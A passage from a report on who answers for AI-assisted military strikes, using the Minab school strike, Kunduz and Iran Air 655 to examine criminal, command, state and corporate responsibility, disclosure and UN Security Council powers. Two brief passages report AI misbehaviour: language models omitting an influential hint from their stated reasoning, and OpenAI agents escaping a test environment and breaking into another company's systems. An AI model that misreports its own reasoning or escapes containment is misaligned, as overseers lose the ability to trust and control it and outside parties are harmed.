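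Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, while even very bad carelessness does not, and Bo moves too quickly from carelessness to recklessness. An officer who looked would have seen the painted walls and playground, but their presence doesn't prove that any officer looked. The reported alerts to recheck old intelligence would be much stronger evidence of awareness. An officer who saw an alert about this site and approved the strike anyway may have been reckless. If a colleague instead dismissed the alert and passed on a file that didn't mention it, the officer who approved the strike may have been careless or not at fault. The mission's finding, as Torpey quotes it, is about what "the United States" was aware of, but a prosecutor in a criminal court would have to prove what a named person was aware of, and to a higher standard than reasonable grounds.

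Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act covers a failure to take precautions, because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The rule doesn't mention schools, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that it covers them.

Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. It requires proof that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. Prosecutors would have to trace the failure to an individual service member. The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a civilian analyst there could not face this charge.

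The record after Kunduz suggests that even this may not happen. The military acknowledged that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar describes the disciplinary measures as minimal.

### What a commander should have known

Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under his or her control were committing or about to commit such crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes the test as knowing about the violation or consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated it, but that is the statute's more lenient test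 for civilian superiors. A general can be guilty without having seen such information if a diligent general would have obtained it.

Prosecutors must also show that the subordinates committed a crime. If everyone who worked on the Minab target made an honest mistake, their commander is not liable under the doctrine, however poor the supervision was. Rona suggests that commanders could face prosecution if they should have known that their own policies would lead to deadly violations of the law, but Article 28 applies only if those violations were themselves crimes.

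The evidence in such a case would be test reports, complaints, earlier mistakes and warnings about old data, along with proof of who received them. A commander cannot avoid the question by pointing to the supplier of the information. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, makes this point about the intelligence services that commanders rely on for distant strikes, and the same argument applies if the supplier is software.

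Investigators may have to test the model when a commander claims that nobody could have known about a fault. Suppose Lavender raised people's scores for changing address, even after evacuation orders had made almost everyone move. A commander who ordered no tests has a weak excuse if a day of testing would have revealed the fault, and a better one if it appeared only in rare combinations of data. Investigators can find out which is true by running the system on altered records, without working out what its weights represent.

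### States and companies

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. What its armed forces do in war counts as its own conduct. State responsibility does not generally require proof of what any individual intended, although some rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, make intent part of the breach.

For Minab, the central question is whether US forces did everything feasible to verify the target. Dated satellite images, the history of the database entry and a record of the checks could answer it without an examination of Maven's software. Rona and Perez both conclude that the United States is responsible, though neither expects it to be held to account soon. Whether the strike also violated the rule of distinction is less certain. Just Security considers hitting a building that was in fact civilian to be a violation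 on its face, but the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military as sufficient.

A claim against a company is the most likely to require a close look at the software. According to Torpey, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. To prove otherwise, a claimant would have to show what was wrong with the product. US law sometimes holds manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm from a defective design however carefully they chose it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use this to show that a court can award damages without hearing any explanation of a decision.

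Wartime cases rarely get as far as a ruling on who was responsible. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A US appeals court rejected the case in 1992, largely because American law bars claims arising from combat.

| Kind of responsibility | What someone has to show | Does anyone have to examine the model? |
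|---|---|---|
| War crime | A person's intent and knowledge, or in some courts recklessness | Rarely; the output that the person saw matters more |
| Dereliction of duty (US military law) | A duty that the person knew or should have known about, and neglected | Rarely |
| Command responsibility | Crimes by subordinates, and a commander who knew or should have known and failed to act | Sometimes, by testing it, to find out what an inquiry would have revealed |
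| State responsibility | Conduct attributable to the state that breached an obligation | Usually not |
| A manufacturer's liability | A defect that caused the harm | Probably |

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines can cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people answer for what their machines do because they know how the machines work and can control them. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and it may change them as it gets new data. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted or controlled what it did, it would be unfair to blame either.

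Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes that armies can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

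Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* extends the argument to current targeting software, claiming that the entity that now determines who dies can neither appear in court nor give its reasons. This claim is overstated for decision-support software, because an officer approves each target and a court can summon that officer. Holding the officer responsible is still difficult, because they may have had good reason to trust the software.

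Responsibility is usually said to lie in the earlier decisions to buy the system, test it, set its limits and rely on it. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons should be shared along the chain of command, since civilian and military leaders control the conditions in which the weapons operate. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land but knows how widely shells scatter, and is to blame for firing them too close to a hospital.

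At an error rate of 1%, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about ten wrong entries. Anyone who knew the error rate could have predicted that the list would include wrong buildings, even though nobody could have predicted which one would be the school.

That alone doesn't make the commander guilty, because a long list drawn up entirely by people would contain errors too. A commander is at fault for accepting a risk that a feasible check would have reduced. Perez thinks deliberately using a system with known flaws could even amount to a form of indirect intent to attack civilians. That seems plausible only if the flaws are serious and the user has ignored an obvious way to limit the harm.

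Devitt (2022) argues that people can be blamed only if they understand the situation, are able to intervene and are free to act. Those who were misinformed are not to blame unless they prevented proper information from reaching them. An army that fields a classifier without measuring its errors falls under this exception. According to the Asser Institute, targeting platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo argues that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

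Shifting responsibility to these earlier decisions doesn't always identify someone who deserves serious blame. Torpey reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the label, perhaps assuming that Central Command would verify it. Each group may have believed that the check was someone else's job. Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. It occurs without AI too, but software adds another point at which people can wrongly assume a check has happened. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, so such a check was at least technically possible.

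When many people share responsibility, blame tends to fall on whoever acted last. Devitt gives the example of an experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two to one, although decades of research show that people monitoring a reliable machine lose concentration. The company escaped criminal liability, and prosecutors pursued only the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. She was at fault, but so were people whose decisions had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous.

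The remaining gap is therefore between the scale of the harm and the fault of any one person. Devitt responds by treating the military itself as morally responsible, following the political scientist Neta Crawford. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt. The state's legal responsibility doesn't depend on who is right, so a government can owe reparations for Minab even if no individual did anything bad enough for a prison sentence.

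### Are people any easier to explain?

In *I, Black Box* (2019), Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and an Army reservist, thinks critics of military AI overestimate how well people can explain themselves. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to answer Tide when asked to name a laundry detergent. None of them gave the word pair as a reason, and they said instead that they liked the box or that their mothers used it. In another, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two women in photographs, then sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. People noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

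Soldiers make similar mistakes. Before the attack in Kunduz, an airman asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This assumed what the airman had questioned. Kovite suggests that AI able to explain itself could be more transparent than people and easier to correct.

Her objection works against anyone who would reject a model only because its inner workings are unreadable, since nobody requires people's brains to be readable. It is a weaker argument for trusting a machine's account of itself, because the language models in Young's tests behaved much like the students, leaving the hint out of their written reasoning in about three cases in ten.

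Kovite also acknowledges that people are fairly good at identifying what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and seemed plausible to them. A satellite photograph in a target folder meets those conditions better than a word pair. Investigators can also compare an officer's account with the folder, the messages and the testimony of colleagues.

The detergent experiment showed that the word pair influenced the students as a group, but not whether it influenced any particular student, because nobody can send her back to choose again without having seen the words. Engineers can do this test with a stored model by changing one input and running it again. It would therefore be reasonable to expect a fuller causal account of the software's decision than of the officer's.

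A justification and an answer require a person. If an officer says he approved a strike because there were armed guards at the gate, lawyers can look for the guards in the photographs and ask why he spared a similar building with guards the week before. Giving that reason also commits him to it, so others can hold him to it next time. A language model will also generate answers to follow-up questions, but those answers don't commit it to anything, and the supplier may have replaced the model before the trial.

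An officer can also lose rank or go to prison, and knowing this gives him a reason to check before he approves. Withdrawing a faulty model may prevent more deaths, but the threat of withdrawal does not deter a model beforehand. The threat of punishment will not make officers check more carefully, however, if they expect to be treated as leniently as those involved in Kunduz.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should be able to explain their decisions wherever the law would require a person to, so that people can't avoid accountability by blaming the software. The officer who approved the strike on Minab then couldn't just say that Maven recommended the site, any more than they could just say that a colleague did.

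## What explanation is owed to civilians and the public?

When officers have to justify a strike, they normally do so to their superiors and occasionally to a military court. Two groups outside the armed forces also have a claim to an explanation. Citizens of the attacking state have one because they pay for the strike and elect the politicians responsible for it. Civilians near the target have one because some of them lose their children or their homes. Since these claims rest on different grounds, a government can satisfy one group without telling the other anything.

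### Lazar's argument for explaining to one's own public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that people who hold power over others owe them more than good results. They must use the power properly, which includes following known rules and answering for mistakes. They must also have the right to use it, which in a democracy comes from the people's authorisation. Citizens can't enforce those limits or withdraw that authorisation if they can't find out what officials are doing. Governing power must therefore meet a "publicity requirement", meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Officials who rely on software can meet that requirement only if they can explain its part in their decisions.

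Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the decisions around the system. He doesn't ask for an account of a network's weights. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian programme that sent thousands of mistaken debt notices. The explanation that mattered was that the software averaged people's incomes in a way the law did not allow. Officials don't have to explain every decision as they make it, as long as they can do so when someone asks.

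Lazar argues that a military owes its explanation of a targeting system to its political community, and can give it to elected representatives in a secure setting. This is his reply to the objection that explaining the system would help the enemy. He thinks a military obviously need not explain AI-assisted decisions to the adversaries it uses them against. But it acts in its citizens' name and with their resources, so their representatives have a right to know how and why it acts.

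This arrangement depends on representatives who can get the information and want it. Voters have to trust what those representatives say they heard in private. In the US Congress, a committee can rarely issue a subpoena without the support of its chair or majority, and the letters about the Minab school came from Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers.

### Civilians who are not adversaries

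Lazar's military example treats everyone affected as an adversary, which overlooks people like the pupils in Minab, who were not adversaries. His argument also gives their families little basis for demanding an explanation, because it rests mainly on authorisation, and nobody in Minab authorised US forces to do anything. Bombing a town is not a way of governing it in his sense either, since governing involves setting and enforcing the norms of an institution.

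Other parts of Lazar's argument help the families more. He accepts that officials also owe explanations to the people whose freedom a system restricts, and he thinks theories of an individual right to explanation complement his own. His discussion of medicine may help the families most. Lazar says patients can reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, because trials can verify that it does, patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. A family in Minab had no trial results and no reason to trust the foreign force choosing targets nearby, and that force's interest in the family's safety competed with its interest in winning. So the people who may die from a system's errors have the least reason to accept it without an explanation.

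An explanation given to families in enemy territory will soon reach the enemy. That justifies leaving some things out, but not facts the enemy already knows, such as whose missile it was.

### The duty to investigate

International law gives the families partial support. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I oblige states to investigate and prosecute grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of people the treaties protect. Customary law obliges them to investigate any war crime their own forces may have committed. Under 2019 guidelines from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, such investigations should be independent, impartial, thorough, prompt and, to some extent, transparent. But, as five European governments have argued in court, international humanitarian law contains no general duty to investigate every civilian death, and these rules don't clearly entitle a relative to see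 an investigation's results.

Human rights law goes further, because courts have read the right to life as including a duty to investigate killings by the state, and relatives can sue to enforce it. The leading decision on how this duty applies to an air strike abroad is the European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). It concerns a 2009 strike near Kunduz, six years before the American attack on the hospital in that city.

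### The fuel tankers near Kunduz

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, and brought in villagers to siphon off fuel. At the nearby German base, an officer whom the judgment calls Colonel K. had video from a surveillance aircraft showing many people around the tankers. The Taliban dressed like civilians, so he could not tell from the video who was an insurgent. An informant told Colonel K.'s staff that everyone there was, and he had them check this with the informant at least seven times. American pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd, but he refused. At 1.49 a.m. the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order. Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8, were among the dead.

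Nobody has established how many people died. Estimates ranged from 14 to 142, and the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilians.

Germany's federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later, after finding it credible that Colonel K. had expected no civilians at the sandbank, as he said. A press release indicated that most of the facts were classified. Hanan had filed a complaint and asked for the file four days before the case closed. Nobody had heard his account when he learned of the closure by letter. His lawyer saw the unclassified parts of the file in October. Hanan then asked a court to order charges, but it dismissed his request, partly because he had not discussed the video, the radio traffic and other evidence in enough detail. The court said it had taken his limited access to the file into account.

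The European Court first had to decide whether Germany owed Hanan an investigation under the European Convention on Human Rights, since the deaths happened in a combat zone that Germany said it did not control. The judges held that it did, for two reasons taken together. International and German law already obliged Germany to investigate a possible war crime by its soldiers, and an agreement with Afghanistan had left Germany as the only state able to prosecute them. The judges declined to hold that opening an investigation would by itself bring such a case under the Convention. Several governments had warned that such a rule would discourage states from investigating.

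Under the judgment, an effective investigation must be able to establish the facts, determine whether the force was justified and identify those responsible. Where necessary, it must cover the planning of the operation as well as the actions of the person who used force. After an AI-assisted strike, that should include the software and databases used to put the target on the list. The victim's family must have access to the investigation as far as their legitimate interests require, and there must be some public scrutiny. However, the judges added that the material may be sensitive and that disclosure is not automatically required.

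They found unanimously that Germany had met this standard. They said Colonel K. should not have taken part in early steps of an inquiry into his own order, but that this had not made the investigation ineffective. The outcome depended on what he had believed, and radio recordings and infrared images that nobody could have tampered with supported his account.

Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding unconvincing, and the criticism has some force from a relative's point of view. The criminal case depended on the colonel's state of mind, so the judges could accept that the number of civilian dead had no bearing on it. For the villages, however, that number was one of the main things to find out.

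The German parliament's inquiry took almost two years and reached a harsher verdict. It concluded that Colonel K. had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the NATO-led force's rules of engagement, and that he should not have ordered the strike. It also called his decision "comprehensible", because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers. The ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a version of the judgment annotated for teaching, asks whether "comprehensible" can be a synonym for "lawful". The two words can't be synonyms, because explaining a decision doesn't justify it.

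A parliamentary inquiry with access to military files is close to what Lazar has in mind. In this case, the inquiry gave the German public a franker assessment than the prosecutor gave Hanan. Relatives in Minab and Gaza can't bring a case like Hanan's against the attacking state, because neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the European Convention.

### Truth and reparation

Additional Protocol I recognises families' right to know the fate of their relatives. It helps people find out where a child is buried, but it doesn't cover the reasons for an attack. Principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 go further. They call for effective investigations, for victims to learn the causes of what happened to them, and for reparation, which can include money, an apology and public disclosure of the facts.

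The principles are not binding, however, and they cover only gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of international humanitarian law. A government that denies any such violation can therefore deny owing anything under them. Families need the facts to prove a violation, but their strongest claim to the facts depends on there having been one. The duty to investigate is more useful at this stage because a credible allegation can trigger it.

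Reparation has been modest even where a state admitted dropping the bombs. Germany paid $5,000 for each of the 91 people killed and 11 injured near Kunduz, or $510,000 in all, without accepting liability. According to Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*, the victims received no other reparation. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany* records that Hanan sued for compensation in 2009 and that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2016. The USS Vincennes case suggests that families from Minab would probably do no better in American courts.

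### Disclosure in the United States

After a serious incident, an American commander usually appoints an officer to investigate, and the military decides how much of the report to publish. It released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages less than seven months after the hospital attack in Kunduz, but more than nine months after the strike on Minab, it had released nothing comparable.

From 2022 the Pentagon also built up offices to reduce and respond to civilian harm. Besides advising commanders, their staff were meant to improve how the military assessed reports from outside groups and how it responded to families, including through acknowledgements and payments. These offices offered families their best chance of an answer when nobody had broken the law, because criminal investigators look for an offence and commanders look for lessons. The Trump administration cut the programmes heavily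 in 2025. In June 2026 Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) called on the Pentagon to reinstate them.

On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report on Minab. House Democrats sent their questions about Maven the same month. In late June, Amnesty International USA complained that Hegseth was still giving the "rote response" that the incident was under investigation. Anthropic, the supplier, could not provide the missing explanation either, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

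In July the Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quoted a Pentagon official's reply that the investigation was "ongoing", although investigators had reportedly submitted their findings in April. Both may be true if senior officers were still reviewing the report. But the senators also asked for a briefing, which suggests they had not yet received even the closed-door explanation that Lazar considers the minimum.

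The September hearing that Oliverio reported was about the broader question of human control. Congress can examine that question without the Minab report, but it would lack the most relevant case. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

Congress can also use legislation and money. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation, two investigations into civilian harm in Yemen and unedited videos of strikes on boats. According to Liang, besides the records of target selection, the draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version had less detail and deferred more to the Pentagon.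 Better internal records would help investigators, but relatives and journalists would still depend on the government to release them. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also found important gaps in what Congress was doing to protect civilians.

None of these provisions had become law by 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text and the House released its own version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The AI rules from June will bind the Pentagon only if Congress includes them in the final version it passes.

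### What secrecy protects

Governments have good reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing a satellite photograph can reveal how much detail the satellite captures, and quoting a phone call reveals that it was intercepted. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, adds that openness about how an AI system works can help attackers feed it false data. She distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own personnel understand a system, from external transparency towards outsiders. Armed forces are much more willing to commit to internal transparency. She expects many military uses of AI to remain secret, but notes that states have disclosed arms transfers and, in some cases, how many nuclear delivery systems they have.

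Disclosure is most dangerous when it reveals what a classifier responds to. If militants learn that changing phones raises a person's score, they will stop changing phones. They could learn this from an explanation of one dead man's score, but his brother would need the same explanation to show that the score was wrong. A public statement can't resolve that conflict, but an independent person with a security clearance could examine the score and interview the family without publishing the method.

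Error rates are easier to disclose. The public mainly needs to know about false alarms, meaning how many of the sites that the software flagged were civilian. An enemy is more interested in misses, and especially in where they happen. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of military lorries in open country and 42% of those beside factories, and a fifth of the lorries are beside factories. The overall rate is

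$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 42\%=10\%$$

A military could publish the overall share of flagged sites that turned out to be civilian, because the 10% figure would not help a driver hide. It could show the breakdown only to a legislative committee, because drivers could use it to choose where to park to hide.

Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal errors, but outsiders can rarely tell when they have. In the Minab case, Iran would gain little from official confirmation that the target entry was years out of date, because newspapers around the world have already reported it. But confirmation would give the families an acknowledgement from the state that killed their children.

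With partial disclosure, officials may release only the facts that excuse them. Deciding in advance what every statement must cover would make this harder. An enemy can also combine details that are harmless individually. If a government gave the exact date of the image behind each of fifty strikes, an enemy could work out which areas it photographs least often. Giving each image's age as a range, such as "more than five years old", would reveal less about the pattern.

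### What a public statement could contain

Suppose the missile that destroyed the warehouse full of flour also killed six people. The army could publish something like this:

> Our missile destroyed the warehouse on 4 May and killed six people. We believed it held rockets. Software proposed the site using a satellite image more than five years old, and an officer approved the strike. Our rules required a second, recent source, and nobody looked for one. We have since checked a random sample of 400 sites that this software proposed, and 60 were civilian. We have suspended use of the software for buildings. We will compensate the families, and an investigator from outside the chain of command will meet them.

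An enemy reading this statement would not learn which features of the roof mattered, what score put a site on the list or which satellite took the picture. The families would learn who killed their relatives, what the army believed and which check it skipped. Voters would learn that about 15% of the proposed sites were civilian, and could ask who had thought that acceptable. The statement would not settle whether anyone had committed a crime. Lawyers might object to admitting so much before a court case, but the army could publish the first sentence within days and add the rest as investigators confirmed it.

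The statement also has to reach the families, which is hard in a place like Minab, where people feared punishment for speaking out. A neutral organisation might have to deliver it. The ICRC would be an obvious candidate if both governments agreed. It carried out its own inquiry into the 2009 strike near Kunduz and reported confidentially to the NATO-led force.

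## What could the UN Security Council demand, and could a state answer?

Families and voters usually have to ask questions through courts, journalists or elected representatives. A government can put the same questions to another government in the UN Security Council, which can order states to hand over information and punish those that refuse. But any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such an order.

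### Powers under the UN Charter

| Article | What it provides | Can a permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The Council may investigate a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one | Usually, though on paper not if it is a party to the dispute |
| 39 | The Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Yes, even if its own conduct is at issue |
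| 51 | A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately | No vote takes place |

An investigation under article 34 generally depends on the cooperation of the states concerned. Article 39 is more powerful because a finding under it lets the Council impose sanctions, authorize military force and issue orders that every UN member has promised to obey. Such an order could cover target databases and software logs.

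The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace. One mistaken strike would probably not qualify by itself, but a system that kept flagging civilian sites in a neighbouring country might. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says the implications of AI for such decisions "remain underdeveloped".

Under article 27, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. But the article requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, which includes votes to investigate it under article 34. On paper, then, the United States could not veto an investigation into its dispute with Iran over the Minab school.

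States now almost never apply the exception. The last clear example was in 1960, when Argentina abstained on a resolution about Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Permanent members have since voted on their own disputes, and governments can avoid having to abstain by calling a dispute a "situation".

The veto also doesn't apply to procedural votes. In 1959 the Council's president ruled that setting up a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos was procedural, so the Council set it up even though the Soviet Union voted against it. The Soviet Union called this illegal, and the Council has not done this regularly. Calling a meeting is also procedural, so a permanent member can't use its veto to keep a strike off the agenda.

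### What self-defence letters contain

Article 51 doesn't specify what a report of self-defence must include. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum of Harvard Law School catalogued more than 400 such communications from 1945 to 2018. A typical letter is short. In it, the state names the attack it is responding to, asserts that its response was necessary and proportionate, and describes the targets in general terms. After bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States wrote that it had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

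A few letters do give a reason for striking a single target. In September 2015 the United Kingdom reported an air strike on a vehicle in Syria and said a man in it had been planning imminent attacks on the United Kingdom. The letter didn't name him or describe the evidence.

In August 1998 the United States struck the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and reported that the facility was being used to produce chemical weapons. American officials cited a soil sample that they said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Sudan asked the Security Council to send a team to examine the site, but the United States saw no need for one and the Council never sent it. The Council therefore had a specific reason for the strike but no independent way to check it.

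No published article 51 letter is known to have explained what part AI played in choosing a target. A state could leave this out and still comply with the article, because the letters are meant to explain why the state used force at all. Whether it chose each target lawfully is a separate legal question.

### Iran Air 655

The fullest answer the Council has received about a single mistaken target concerns the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that destroyed an Airbus airliner with two missiles on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's automated combat system, Aegis, merged radar tracks, gave each one a number and displayed them to the crew. Aegis could also engage targets automatically, but the captain, William Rogers, authorised the launch himself.

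The Pentagon acknowledged the same day that its ship had shot down the airliner, but its account of why was wrong on every main point:

| | First Pentagon account | The ship's recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside the commercial air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing, above 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification signal | Linked to F-14 fighters | Civilian |

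On 6 July the United States reported to the Council under article 51 that the crew of the Vincennes, after repeated warnings, had fired on what they believed was a hostile military aircraft. Iran asked for a meeting, and on 14 July Vice-President George H. W. Bush spoke to the Council for the United States. He said the ship had acted in self-defence, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly towards a battle.

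By then a US Navy team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty was studying the magnetic tapes on which Aegis had recorded its radar tracks and the operators' actions. The Pentagon published a redacted version of the team's report on 19 August, 47 days after the attack. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed the crew's misreading on stress.

The records also suggested where the false military signal came from. After the airliner had left the area around Bandar Abbas airport, an operator probably still had his equipment set to read signals from there, and it picked up a military aircraft. Aegis received the signal correctly, but the crew attributed it to the airliner.

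Fisher and Kingma (2001), who studied the case as a failure of data quality, identified another possible source of confusion. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, Fogarty was too quick to clear the system, because its design had made the mistake easier.

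Meanwhile, Iran had asked the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to investigate. On 20 July the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 616, which expressed distress and condolences and welcomed the ICAO inquiry and both governments' promises to cooperate with it. The resolution didn't condemn the United States, which voted for it.

ICAO's investigators could use recordings from civil air traffic control, but for events on board the ship they relied largely on the Navy's findings. They confirmed that the airliner had been climbing inside its corridor and transmitting a civilian signal. They also found that most of the ship's warnings had gone out on a military frequency that airliners couldn't receive. In March 1989 ICAO's governing council deplored the shooting and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft. Iran, which had also wanted a finding of responsibility,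 sued the United States at the International Court of Justice that year. In 1996 the United States settled and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

The American government's answer left out that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which the government did not publicly acknowledge until the early 1990s. The recordings corrected the crew's account of the airliner within weeks, but the public still depended on the government to disclose embarrassing facts.

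Several conditions made even this much possible. The United States admitted firing the missiles, and Aegis had recorded the event automatically. Iran and its neighbours had their own recordings, so a false account of the flight would have been risky. Both governments already belonged to a technical agency and agreed to cooperate with it. It probably also helped that the resolution called for facts rather than an admission of guilt.

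The Soviet Union withheld that cooperation after one of its fighters shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in September 1983. It vetoed a Council resolution about the shootdown, and its divers secretly recovered the flight recorders, so ICAO had to report that year without them. ICAO completed its investigation in 1993, after Russia had handed over the tapes.

No agency investigates target databases the way ICAO investigates aviation incidents. Iran can document what stood on the land in Minab, but it has no copy of the American target entry to compare with an official account.

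### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting. The United Nations' summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, describes a general discussion of risks and rewards. The United States called a second meeting in December 2024. Its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned that hackers could use AI to make cyberattacks harder to trace and that repressive governments were using AI to surveil journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

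South Korea's president chaired the third formal meeting, an open debate on 24 September 2025. According to the UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres asked for human control over every use of force, as well as legal reviews, human accountability and greater transparency for military AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that countries that don't trust each other need technical ways to verify any agreement on AI, as they did for nuclear weapons.

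The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* summarises what governments said. Portugal's president wanted human control, decision and accountability at the heart of the use of force. Poland's president thought the Council could lead the development of rules for AI in armed conflict. Slovenia's president called Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine testing grounds for new military technology. The American representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In the UN summary, no speaker asked a government to explain a particular strike.

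Members also disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Some wanted the Council to anticipate new threats, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular worried about pre-empting talks elsewhere, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

France convened the next high-level meeting on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the meeting was about the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Targeting software raises a different problem, because a classifier that flags the wrong building is still performing its assigned task.

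Proposals at that meeting for reporting AI incidents could matter for targeting. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted accurate and rapid reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If the definition covered recommendations from military AI, a state might have to report a case like Minab. But the speakers were discussing the most advanced commercial systems, and armed forces would probably ask for an exemption.

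The permanent members differed widely on how to govern AI. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, and the British foreign secretary asked AI companies for transparency. Shang and Tan (2026), writing in Chinese for Xinhua, report that Russia's deputy ambassador called human control of AI the first priority but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Under that approach, nobody outside a state could check whether its AI was really under human control.

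China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

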